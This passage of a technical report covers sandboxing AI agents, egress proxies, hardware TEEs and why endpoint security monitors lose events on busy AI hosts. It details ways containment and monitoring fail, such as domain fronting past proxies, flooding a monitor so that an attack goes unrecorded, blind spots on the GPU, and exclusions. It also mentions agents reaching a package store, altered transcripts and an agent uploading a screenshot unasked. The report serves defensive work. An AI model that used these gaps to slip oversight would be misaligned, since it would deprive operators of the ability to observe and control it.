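| Firecracker | The monitor and its jailer, or KVM or other host code that handles the guest's traffic | Under 125 ms; under 5 MB plus the guest's own memory | Storage much slower in 2020 tests |
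| Kata Containers | The chosen monitor, the file server, or KVM or other host code | Depends on the monitor | Depends on the monitor |

The choice of sandbox often depends on what a cloud company will maintain. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Google's Kubernetes service offers managed gVisor sandboxes and Microsoft's offers managed Kata. Amazon's offers neither, so its customers have to install and patch either one themselves. Google also keeps a pool of sandboxes running so that a new one is available in less than a second, but the idle sandboxes use memory.

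### Giving a sandbox a GPU

The simplest way to avoid exposing the GPU driver to an agent is to keep the GPU out of the agent's sandbox. Perot and Chen did this in their demonstration. The inference server ran in one gVisor sandbox with access to eight GPUs, and the agents ran in other sandboxes and sent requests to the server over the network.

An agent that trains models or writes GPU programs needs access to the GPU, and in an ordinary container that exposes the host's driver. gVisor puts a component called nvproxy in between, which passes on only the driver requests it recognises from common GPU programs. An agent could still exploit a driver flaw that a permitted request can trigger. Perot and Chen turned on every category of driver function, more than a server that only runs models should need. Their instructions also install version 1.19.0 of Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which was current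 in April but has a race condition that Nvidia fixed in 1.19.1. Anyone copying the setup now should turn on only the categories they need and install a version with the fix.

With Kata, an operator can pass a whole GPU to the virtual machine if the monitor supports it, which moves the driver into the guest. The host then relies on the IOMMU and the GPU's own firmware. Only one guest can use the GPU at a time. Firecracker does not support GPUs, so it cannot be used for these agents.

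Passing through a whole device seems the best option for untrusted GPU code because it is the only one of these options that takes the driver off the host, though it also costs the most per job.

### Where data can go

During the gVisor demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page but could not show it in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and replied with the link. This did no harm because the picture showed a public website. The kernel barrier worked throughout but did not prevent the upload, and OpenClaw could have uploaded a customer's file just as easily.

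Egress control restricts the outside connections an agent can make. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, the sandbox has no network connection, only a local channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each destination against a list and makes the connection on the agent's behalf. The missing network connection matters because, although many programs use a proxy when the operator gives them its address, some ignore the setting, including the standard web function in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. Such a program would bypass the proxy by default if the sandbox had a direct route to the internet, but without one it fails to connect.

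A list of names is also harder to enforce than to write, because standard Kubernetes rules work with numerical addresses, which change often for large services. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* compares the alternatives. Google's version of name-based rules handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft warns that its version may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second from one group of containers. Amazon's standard network component has no name-based rules.

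The best-known gap comes from encryption. When a program opens an encrypted connection, a simple proxy can read the server name the program gives, but nothing sent after that. Large hosting companies serve many websites from the same machines, so a program can give an approved name when it connects and then ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. This is called domain fronting, and it works wherever the hosting company allows it.

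To close the gap, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. The sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate for every site, which takes some maintenance and breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. The proxy can then read everything the agent sends and receives, so it becomes a valuable target. Decryption also doesn't stop an approved site from passing data on, as in AIR's attack on Vercel.

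A proxy that adds credentials to requests also has to decrypt the traffic if the service uses encryption. A custom tool outside the sandbox avoids this decryption. For example, an agent could ask the tool to fetch a code repository, and the tool would log in and return the files. However, someone has to build a tool for each service.

A proxy keeps the key out of the sandbox only if the key doesn't come back in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that a service may repeat a request's headers in its response, or redirect the request to another site with the key attached. Planted text could also give the agent an attacker's key for an approved service, which the agent could then use to upload files to the attacker's account. A proxy would prevent this if it replaced every key instead of only filling in missing ones.

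### A hardened Kubernetes sandbox

Suppose an operations agent is investigating a fault and reads a log line that an attacker wrote. The line persuades it to write and run a script. The script looks for credentials, then attacks the kernel, then tries to download more code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* works through this attack against a sample sandbox, with these settings:

| Setting | Attack it blocks |
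|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName: gvisor` | A direct attack on the host's kernel |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Stealing the pass that Kubernetes normally puts in each container and using it on the cluster |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | Starting with administrator rights inside the container |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Gaining those rights through a program that carries them |
| `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` | Using single administrator powers, such as changing the network |
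| `seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}` | Reaching rarely used kernel functions |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | Replacing the sandbox's own programs |
| Image identified by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents | Substituting an altered image under the same name |
| One processor, 1 GiB of memory, 512 MiB of storage | Starving other programs on the machine |
| No outgoing connections | Downloading more code or sending data out |
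| A new sandbox for each session | Leaving a trap for the next user |

In the example, the script finds no pass to steal, its kernel attack reaches gVisor instead of the host kernel, and its download fails. The paper identifies a flaw in gVisor itself as the remaining risk. It bases these conclusions on the design and did not measure attack rates or overhead.

The example sets no limit on the number of processes, so a script could try to exhaust them. Kubernetes administrators have to set that limit on the machine instead. The example also includes a rule that kills any sandboxed process that opens the place where a pass would normally be. The rule probably would not trigger, because it runs in the host's kernel through eBPF, while gVisor handles file requests itself. This matters little here, because there is no pass to find.

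The sample network policy is a bigger concern. It applies to the agent rather than the sandbox, and it lets the agent look up any domain name. That leaves open the DNS channel that Hadad found in AgentCore. Restricting lookups to approved names would close most of it.

A sandbox with no network and read-only system files also cannot install packages in the usual way. The operator can build the packages into the image, which works for predictable tasks. For other tasks, someone will probably ask for access to a package store, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one. A store that serves only files copied in beforehand, and cannot fetch anything itself, is safer than one that forwards requests.

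### Airlock

Airlock, from November 2026, runs an agent and its supervisor in separate TEEs. The agent has no network card or disk of its own, and the two TEEs exchange data through shared memory that the host cannot read or change.

The supervisor also keeps a log outside the machine, in a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has confirmed the record. An agent that also defeats the supervisor can stop honest logging from then on but cannot erase what the ledger already holds. It can hide at most the last few seconds of earlier file access, name lookups and unencrypted requests. This protection is useful given the altered transcripts at OpenAI.

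Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost with 12 agent tasks, each run six times, and with tests of individual parts:

| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Whole task, with the outside ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Local work within a task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
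| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |

Throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent for large transfers between the agent and the supervisor, and by no more than 14 per cent for most file operations. The exception was a 35 per cent fall when writing small pieces of data and waiting for each to reach the disk, as databases often do.

The 7 per cent slowdown looks small mainly because the agent spent over 70 per cent of each task waiting for the model. With a model twice as fast, the same extra local work would add about 10 per cent. The figure is also noisy. Disk-heavy tasks ran 4 per cent faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

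These results come from a small development board that imitates Arm's TEE hardware in software, because no commercial processor with that hardware was available. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster. The baseline is an agent already running in a protected virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out the overhead of moving to one from an ordinary container. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' help. One alternative is to move the supervisor to a DPU, a network card with its own processors.

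If OpenAI's agents had run in Airlock with permission to use Artifactory, they could still have attacked it. The supervisor would have recorded those connections, which might have shortened the investigation.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Airlock is not designed to defend against attackers who can touch the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on Intel and AMD servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

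*Battering RAM* redirected memory accesses on servers with DDR4 memory, using a board that cost about $50. It defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used TEE designs. *WireTap* recorded traffic to DDR4 memory and recovered a key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports. This worked because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE.fail* extended the method to DDR5 memory, where it worked against Intel's newer TDX as well as SEV-SNP. The keys it stole could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs.

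An agent cannot install a circuit board, so these attacks don't help it escape from a locked data centre. They matter to a company that keeps its model weights on someone else's machines, because the hardware owner's staff can open the case. Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as out of scope for their TEEs.

Someone who holds an attestation key stolen from one machine can make another, unprotected machine appear to a remote customer to be a genuine TEE. That affects one of Airlock's proposed uses, in which a website checks that a request comes from an agent confined by an approved supervisor. None of the three attacks targeted Arm's design, but a website relying on a similar check with Intel or AMD hardware would need some other reason to trust the machine's owner.

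### Separate machines for agents that can hack

Dinaburg's trial and PwnEscape both suggest that a capable attacker can break out of a virtual machine, and Rowhammer attacks can cross between programs on a shared GPU. An operator can avoid sharing by giving the agent its own physical machine. If the agent breaks out of its sandbox there, it finds no other tenants on the machine and, if the operator has been careful, no credentials.

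Running only one job on each server is expensive, because the same server could hold thousands of microVMs. Preparing the server for the next job also takes far longer than the 125 milliseconds it can take to start a microVM. An agent that gains full control of the hardware might change the firmware on a disk or network card, and the change would survive reinstalling the operating system, so the operator has to check or replace the firmware between jobs.

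Dedicated machines would also have done little about the first stage of the OpenAI incident, because the agents could have reached Artifactory just as easily from separate machines unless those machines had restricted network access.

Dedicated hardware seems worth the money for tests of hacking ability with the model's safeguards switched off, because the agent is trying to break software and there is little good evidence that virtual machines can contain such agents. Large tests involve too many agents to give each its own machine, but an operator can reserve a group of machines and run each agent in its own microVM. An escape then exposes other agents in the same test, but not the company's other work. The proxy and the logs belong on machines outside the group.

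Dedicated machines are hard to justify for ordinary coding agents. Leaked credentials and planted instructions are more likely problems, and a proxy outside the sandbox protects against both better than a dedicated machine does.

### How many people use a sandbox

Many users of coding agents do not sandbox them. Of the 68 users in Prasakis's October 2026 survey, 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. Among those who had never tried one, 60 per cent had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

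Prasakis calls the results anecdotal. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and these recruits included members of a start-up community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the wider population may use sandboxes even less. But the survey may also have undercounted sandbox use, because Claude Code and Codex have built-in sandboxes that some people may not have thought of when they answered.

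The survey also asked 33 current and former users what had caused them trouble. Eight mentioned networking, eight mentioned setting up their tools and logins again, and seven mentioned sharing files. YoloFS, a related study cited by Rashidi, examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent free access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

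Prasakis built SideKernel to make sandboxing easier. It starts a microVM with one command, shares the current folder automatically and keeps the user's Claude login in a proxy on the Mac. The login enters the sandbox only if the user first signs in there, and SideKernel then deletes it. In 23 tests of useful features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. Prasakis also wrote the tests, which measured convenience rather than resistance to attack.

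Some of that convenience weakens the isolation. The agent can change anything in the shared folder, including the kinds of project file that Pillar's researchers used to get code running outside a sandbox. Network ports that the agent opens appear automatically on the Mac. The user can block all internet access except to Claude's own service, but cannot yet approve other sites individually. Even with these gaps, the sandbox protects the rest of the user's files, which is more protection than most of the respondents had.

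### Government advice

The US standards agency, NIST, has published mostly drafts. One draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving AI systems their own permissions, separate from those of people and other programs, and limiting each agent to what its role requires. It also recommends cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its credentials, and taking the same precautions with agents that do defensive security work as with privileged users.

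For an agent that runs code, this advice limits what an attacker can do with a stolen identity. The Kubernetes example goes further by giving the sandbox no identity. But restricting permissions does not contain a kernel attack, so an operator still has to choose a barrier.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) shows that the agency was still working on its technical content that spring. More concrete guidance may come from a project to select security controls for particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but includes an outline only for predictive AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, NIST (2026) released a draft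 catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the most detailed federal advice on sandboxes is a finished document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume after an incident. OpenAI's restart in early July, after an incomplete repair, shows why this matters.

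*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave broadly similar advice in August, calling for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents.

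## Security monitoring on heavily loaded AI machines

Any barrier can fail, so operators also watch their machines for signs of an attack. An endpoint monitor runs on the host itself and shares its processors and memory with the AI work, so it is most likely to miss an attack when the machine is busiest.

### How a Linux monitor records an event

Many Linux security monitors run partly in the kernel and partly as an ordinary program. In the kernel, small eBPF programs record events, such as a process starting, a file opening or a connection to another machine. They put each record in a fixed-size memory buffer. The ordinary program, called the reader, takes the records out, adds details such as the container's name, and raises an alert if they match a detection rule.

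Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, it checks that the program will finish and use memory safely. This check makes eBPF less risky than a custom kernel module, but it limits how complicated the programs can be. Most of the analysis therefore happens in the user-space program that reads their output.

Each eBPF program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's code where it can run. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that the choice of hook determines whether a monitor can stop an action. A program on a Linux Security Module (LSM) hook runs before a sensitive operation completes and can refuse it, while a program on a tracepoint runs after the event and can only report it. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, relies on tracepoints, so the action has usually happened by the time it raises an alert.

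A monitor of this kind covers only the kernel it runs in, so stronger isolation makes an agent harder to watch. If an agent runs in a microVM, a monitor on the host can observe the virtual machine's process and network traffic but not the agent's individual commands, which the guest's kernel handles. An operator can put another monitor inside the guest, but an agent that takes over the guest's kernel could switch that monitor off.

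### What happens when the reader falls behind

The eBPF programs run as part of whatever activity triggered them, so they keep recording when the machine is busy. But the program that reads their records from the buffer has to wait for processor time like any other. *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024), which describes an eBPF tool for research computing, warns that a reader program without priority may get too little time under heavy load. The buffer then fills up and the monitor loses records.

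Suppose a reader can handle 150,000 events a second and receives 100,000. AI work then takes half its processor time, so it can handle only 75,000. These figures are hypothetical.

share lost = 1 − (events read ÷ events received) = 1 − (75,000 ÷ 100,000) = 25%

The loss does not start immediately, because the buffer absorbs the extra events for a while. If each event takes 200 bytes, an 8 MiB buffer holds about 42,000 of them, and the backlog grows by 25,000 a second:

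time until the buffer fills = 42,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds

A bigger buffer helps with short bursts but not with sustained load. To get through ten minutes of this shortage without losing events, the monitor would need a buffer of about 3 GB. The last event in that buffer would wait 200 seconds for the reader, so an alert about a stolen password could arrive more than three minutes late.

The total size of the buffers can also be misleading, because older kernels give each processor core its own buffer. A burst of activity on one core can overflow that core's buffer while the others are nearly empty. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) points out that newer kernels offer a buffer that all cores share, and advises developers to plan for recovering from lost data.

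### More events, and less time to read them

Agents that write software generate many events because building and testing programs involves many small processes and files. Cycode's *How We Optimized CI/MON eBPF Sensor to Handle Thousands of Events* reports that building a container image that adds one tiny program to a standard Linux system produced over 4,500 events. A hundred such builds would produce 450,000 events, which the reader in the example would take three seconds to process at full speed and six at half speed.

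Agents also repeat commands. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured 144 coding tasks that Claude Code carried out with two models. In 85 per cent of the tasks with one model and 97 per cent with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. In the longest case it ran the command 56 times.

However, these agents averaged only 13.2 per cent of one core with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6 per cent with GLM-4.7-Flash. Zheng and colleagues estimate that even 64 agents would use less than 36 per cent of their 24-core machine. A machine that only runs coding agents may therefore have plenty of spare processor time for a monitor most of the day. But the averages don't show short bursts, and the team sampled usage once a second, which is too infrequent to show whether a burst would delay a monitor long enough to fill its buffer.

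Inference servers have the opposite pattern. They probably start few new processes once running, but they can use a lot of CPU time. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain that the CPU has to turn text into tokens, schedule requests and start each piece of work on the GPUs. Agents give the CPU more text to convert because they resend the whole conversation at every step. The GPU can reuse most of its earlier work, but the CPU has to convert all the text again.

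In tests on servers with four or eight GPUs, Chung and colleagues found that requests often timed out under the smallest allocation of processor cores. When requests did finish, an ample allocation cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. Such shortages are common. The team examined 4.65 million job records from two university clusters and found users who had requested a single core for four or eight GPUs.

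Chung and colleagues measured inference speed, not monitor speed, so their results are indirect evidence. They also created the shortage by restricting the inference server to some of a machine's 64 cores. The other cores may be idle, and a monitor on the host could use one. The risk is greater when the monitor runs inside a small virtual machine and competes with the inference server for every core. Linux normally divides a core's time about equally among programs of the same priority, so one other busy program on the reader's core would be enough to halve the reader's speed.

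### When memory runs out

The coding agents in the study by Zheng and colleagues are more likely to run short of memory than of processor time. One task used 264 MB on average but peaked at 4,060 MB, about 15 times as much. Such peaks lasted only a second or two. If an operator decides how many agents to run on a machine based on their average memory use, the machine will occasionally run out, and the kernel will then kill a process to free some memory.

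When a machine runs out of memory, the kernel usually kills a large process, which is more likely to be a test or a compiler than the monitor. But monitors often have memory limits of their own. *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* describes five years of building a security monitor at the software company Datadog. In it, Fournier warns that the kernel may kill a monitor that uses too much memory, which leaves an immediate gap in coverage. This is more likely on a busy host, because a monitor may need more memory as it tracks more processes.

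Datadog prefers to give the monitor's tables a fixed size, which makes memory use predictable. But a full table has no room for new processes. Some tables discard old entries to make room, but the monitor may still need them. Neither design works well if the table is too small for the number of processes an agent starts.

Heavy load can also make a monitor misinterpret the events it does receive. Linux reuses process numbers, so a monitor that misses a new program's start event may attribute the program's actions to the one that previously had its number. Events can also arrive out of order, so that a program seems to open a file before it has started. Fournier's team holds events for a few milliseconds to sort them, and checks the monitor's records against the kernel's when they seem inconsistent.

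### Exclusions

An endpoint monitor can also slow down the work it is monitoring. The usual remedy is an exclusion, a setting that makes the monitor ignore a program, file or folder. In its troubleshooting guide for Defender for Endpoint on Linux, Microsoft tells administrators to find the program that generates the most events and exclude it, after carefully checking that this is safe. The guide's examples involve PostgreSQL, a database.

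On a machine that runs coding agents, the programs at the top of that list would probably be the shell, the Python interpreter, and tools that install packages and build software. An attacker who takes control of an agent would use the same programs. Excluding them might solve the performance problem, but it would also hide much of the activity the monitor is meant to detect.

Defender's exclusions also differ in scope. Antivirus exclusions still allow other parts of the product to raise alerts, but global exclusions do not. *Manage global exclusion policies for Linux across both AV and EDR* (Dange, 2025) explains that global exclusions work at the sensor, before either the antivirus or the alert system processes the event. They do not affect scans an administrator starts by hand. Microsoft says global exclusions can help performance but warns that any exclusion lowers protection.

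CrowdStrike's Falcon, another commercial monitor, has a similar setting. According to SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions*, people mostly use it to improve performance, but Falcon then doesn't report or prevent anything at the excluded paths. SonicWall recommends exclusions only for hosts where Falcon's overhead would otherwise be unacceptable. Busy inference servers are likely to meet that condition.

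Exclusions may be more dangerous than overload. An overloaded monitor recovers when the work finishes, and a good one counts the events it lost. An exclusion stays until somebody removes it, and the count of lost events can remain at zero because the monitor is configured to ignore the excluded ones. An operator who needs an exclusion can give it an expiry date and make it as narrow as possible, for example by excluding the folder that holds a model's weights rather than the whole inference server.

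### Measured losses

Falco's maintainers have published rough figures from users, which they advise readers to take "with a grain of salt":

| Events per second, per processor | What users reported |
|---|---|
| Under about 1,000 | Usually no problem |
| Under about 1,500 | Should not be a problem |
| Over 3,000 | Probably harder to keep up |
| Over 164,000 | Seen on one machine with 128 processors; no solution yet |

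The maintainers' sample log comes from a machine with 96 processors that produced about 93,500 events a second, or 970 per processor, and lost none. The machine in the last row would have produced about 21 million events a second. The maintainers also point out that the type of event and the length of bursts matter as much as the rate, and that artificial tests can reach very high rates without losing events.

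They consider losing 1 to 2 per cent of events acceptable on a few of an organisation's busiest servers. On the machine in the sample log, 1 per cent would be about 81 million events a day. Most of those would be harmless, but nobody could inspect them to confirm that.

The most thorough measurements come from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, who deliberately flooded several monitors with events for 30 seconds at a time:

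| Monitor | Events lost on 1 core | Events lost on 32 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% |
| LTTng | None | About 60–72% |

A third system, Linux Audit, lost nearly everything once the flood reached 1 per cent of its top speed.

Sysdig lost more on the larger machine because it uses a single reader no matter how many cores produce events. If the reader handles 68 of every 100 events from one core, with 32 cores it would handle 68 of every 3,200, a loss of about 98 per cent. That is close to the measured result, although on the small machine the reader also had to share its core with the workload producing the events. Falco's main event stream is also single-threaded, and GPU servers tend to have many cores, so a powerful AI server could be harder for Falco to monitor than a small one.

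A flood is close to the worst case. Jiang and colleagues also used Ubuntu 18.04, so current software may do better. In their other, more realistic test, they simulated 20 visitors using a busy website, then attacked a second website on the same 16-core server. Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit each failed to record the attacker's connection in at least 107 of 120 attempts. Putting the two websites in separate cgroups with their own processor limits hardly helped, because the busy site's events overwhelmed the shared reader even though the site stayed within its limit.

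Companies that build monitors confirm the problem but give fewer numbers. Ghigoff, Ribas and colleagues write in *Scaling real-time file monitoring with eBPF* that some of Datadog's more sensitive workloads produce up to 5,000 relevant system calls a second, and that an early version of the company's monitor lost events on some hosts. They give no loss rate.

### From lost events to missed attacks

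When a monitor loses events, the share of attacks it misses depends on how many events each rule needs and how many rules each attack triggers. If each event independently has a 25 per cent chance of being lost, a rule that looks for one event would work 75 per cent of the time. A rule that needs three events in sequence would work only 42 per cent of the time, because all three have to arrive (0.75³). If an attack triggers three rules that each look for a different single event, and any one rule is enough to raise an alert, the monitor would catch the attack 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

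In practice, event losses come in bursts rather than independently, so a monitor can lose every event from an attack that happens during a large build. An attacker who controls an agent could also cause such a burst. An agent might cause one by accident, since a task that involves breaking the rules may also involve compiling a lot of code.

Researchers and vendors have seen busy machines overwhelm security monitors, so the mechanism is well established. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often monitors miss attacks on machines that are training or running AI models. The effect of overload could be negligible on a large server with idle cores and serious on a small virtual machine running dozens of agents.

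Operators can test on their own machines how much AI load weakens an alert rule. They could perform a harmless action that should trigger the alert, such as opening a decoy password file, several hundred times while the machine is idle and again under full AI load, then compare the number of alerts.

### Inside the GPU

Even a monitor that loses no events records little of what happens on the GPU. Endpoint monitors mostly track system calls and other kernel activity on the host. A program must go through the kernel to open the GPU and set up memory, but after that it can usually send work to the GPU without a system call for each piece. A Rowhammer attack could therefore look like an ordinary program using the GPU for a long time.

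A monitor can get a partial view of GPU activity by attaching eBPF programs to the libraries that send work to the GPU. *SysOM-AI* (2026) does this to diagnose slow AI training. It records calls that start programs on an Nvidia GPU or coordinate several GPUs. Its agent uses about 200 MB of memory on each machine and needs no changes to the training code.

This approach was designed to diagnose slow jobs, and it has several weaknesses as a security measure. It records that a program started work on the GPU, but not what the GPU code did. One call can replay a long recorded sequence of work, so the number of calls doesn't reliably indicate the amount of activity. A hostile program could avoid the library functions that the monitor watches. SysOM-AI also samples processor activity, by default 99 times a second, which is enough to find a slow function but could miss a brief attack.

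Monitoring can also slow the machine. Fournier explains that hooks on library functions usually add more overhead than hooks in the kernel because each one requires two extra switches between the program and the kernel. Chung and colleagues found that a delay in starting work on one GPU can leave the others waiting. A security probe in the code that starts GPU work would add delay where an inference server is most sensitive to it, though how much it would slow a real server is unclear.

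The GPU's counters measure how heavily the card is used but not what it is used for, so hidden cryptocurrency mining can look like AI work.

### Reserving resources and filtering events

The simplest remedy for a starved reader is to reserve a processor core and some memory for it. In the worked example, a reserved core would restore the reader to 150,000 events a second and end the losses. Chung and colleagues price a cloud processor core at 3 to 6 cents an hour, compared with $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs, so one core adds about 0.1 per cent to the bill. They also warn that assigning cores to particular programs cannot make up for having too few overall. Taking a core from an inference server that is already short of them will slow the server down.

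Reserved resources also need an upper limit. Jiang and colleagues tested monitors that take as much processor time as they need to avoid losing events. With these monitors, a flood of events slowed other applications by up to 59.1 per cent on average, so an attacker could use the monitor to disrupt the host. Their design, NoDrop, makes each program process its own events using its own share of the processor. It lost no events in their tests and slowed applications by an average of 6.58 per cent compared with plain Linux. But it requires a different kind of monitor, so operators cannot get the same result by changing a setting in Falco.

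Filtering events in the kernel reduces the reader's work. Datadog's file monitor uses two kinds of filter, called approvers and discarders. An approver is a value taken from a detection rule, such as the name of the password file, and lets matching events through. A discarder is a value, such as a folder of temporary files, that the reader has found can never match a rule. Ghigoff and colleagues report that these filters remove up to 94 per cent of events before they reach the buffer.

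At that rate, only 6,000 of the 100,000 events in the example would reach the reader. Even at half speed, the reader could keep up until the host produced 1.25 million events a second. But the busiest machine in Falco's table would still send it about 1.26 million events a second after filtering, more than eight times what it could read at full speed.

An agent host may also benefit less than Datadog does. The filters work well when only a few files matter, but an operator watching an agent may want a record of every command it runs. Investigators who later discover a new kind of attack cannot examine events that the kernel discarded. Falco's maintainers add that filtering takes time inside the program that triggered the event, so heavy filtering can slow that program. A monitor can instead reserve part of its buffer for the most important events, such as new programs starting, and drop routine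 file reads first.

Ghigoff and colleagues write that their design results in "no dropped events", even under heavy workloads, but they publish no test of this claim, and Datadog sells the product. Fournier, who worked on the same monitor, writes only that filtering reduces the loss. Fournier also disputes the common claim that eBPF has a negligible effect on performance, and reports that some hooks made Datadog's production systems accept connections more slowly. Operators should test claims of no overhead and no loss on a fully loaded machine.

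### Counting what the monitor loses

A monitor that loses events should at least report the loss. Falco can report how many events it lost and sort many of them into broad types, such as program starts, file openings and network connections. The type matters because losing a record of a program starting is worse than losing a record of a file closing.

An hourly average can hide a serious gap. If the reader in the example loses 25,000 events a second for one minute and none for the rest of the hour, it loses 1.5 million of 360 million events, or 0.4 per cent. This is well below the 1 to 2 per cent that Falco's maintainers consider acceptable, but the reader still misses a quarter of the events in that minute. Alerts should therefore depend on losses over a few seconds, not an hourly percentage.

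Loss counters may not include events that a hook failed to record. According to Fournier, some hooks silently skip events when too many calls are in progress at once. A monitor that the kernel has killed reports no losses at all, so another machine should check that it is still running. If the counters show losses or the monitor has stopped, the operator can pause the agents until the monitor recovers. This loses some work but prevents the agents from running unobserved.

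### Blocking instead of alerting

Rules that block an action in the kernel don't depend on the buffer or the reader. A program attached to an LSM hook allows or denies an action before it completes, so the rule still works when the reader is short of CPU time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends Tetragon, an eBPF monitor that can terminate a process as well as report it.

Blocking works best for actions that an agent never has a good reason to take, such as reading another user's keys or loading code into the kernel. For these actions, it is probably the strongest protection against overload. It is much less suitable for ambiguous behaviour. An agent that downloads and runs a program may be installing a dependency or an attacker's tool, and blocking both would stop many legitimate tasks.

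A rule meant to block an event also has to use a hook that can block it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* presents a policy language that rejects blocking rules on hooks that can only observe events. Without this check, an administrator might write a rule to block an event and get only an alert. Even a correct rule fails once an attacker controls the kernel, as SELinux does.

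### Monitoring from outside the host

Some useful evidence comes from other machines, where load on the AI host cannot take resources from the monitor. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends watching the logs of the Kubernetes control system for an agent that suddenly makes new kinds of requests or far more requests than usual. It also recommends watching the gateway that approves an agent's tool calls, because a sudden rise in refusals is a strong sign that planted text is steering the agent. An operator who sees this can cut off the agent's access by revoking its credentials, even if its process keeps running.

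A DPU can bring independent monitoring closer to the host. The card has its own processors and memory, so a busy inference server cannot take processor time from security software running on it. It can inspect and block network traffic, and an attacker who takes over the host's operating system does not automatically control the card. Claims of "no overhead" are more plausible for a DPU than for software on the host, at least for the host's processors. The card still costs money and uses power, and reading the host's memory uses some of the bandwidth between them.

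A DPU gives only a partial view of the machine. Network traffic alone does not show which command an agent ran or which file it opened, and if the traffic is encrypted, the card may detect only its destination and volume. The card also cannot monitor data that never passes through it, such as messages between an agent and an inference server on the same machine, or transfers over direct links between GPUs.

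Some DPU monitors read the host's memory to work out which processes are running. They need to know how the kernel arranges its data, which changes between versions. They also take snapshots, so they can miss a process that starts and finishes between two snapshots. Similarly, Ghigoff and colleagues rejected periodic file scans because an attacker can change a file and restore it before the next scan. Reading the host's memory also doesn't reveal what is in the GPU's memory, and a TEE prevents the DPU from reading the memory that the TEE protects.

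A DPU is a good place to enforce network rules and keep logs that the host cannot alter, but it cannot replace a monitor in the host's kernel. For most operators, a reserved core, a short list of blocking rules and an alarm for lost events would be cheaper first steps.

### NIST on capacity and monitoring

The draft AI profile by Megas and colleagues is organised around the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's "Protect" outcomes include maintaining enough capacity to keep systems available, and its "Detect" outcomes include monitoring hardware, software and the environments in which programs run. Because the framework lists capacity and monitoring under different headings, different teams could easily handle them.

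On an AI host, keeping the service available can conflict with monitoring it for security. A team that plans capacity only for the model may keep the service available by giving it every core and excluding it from monitoring. An operator can achieve both goals by including the monitor's processor time and memory in the capacity plan and testing the monitor's alerts at the machine's highest expected load.
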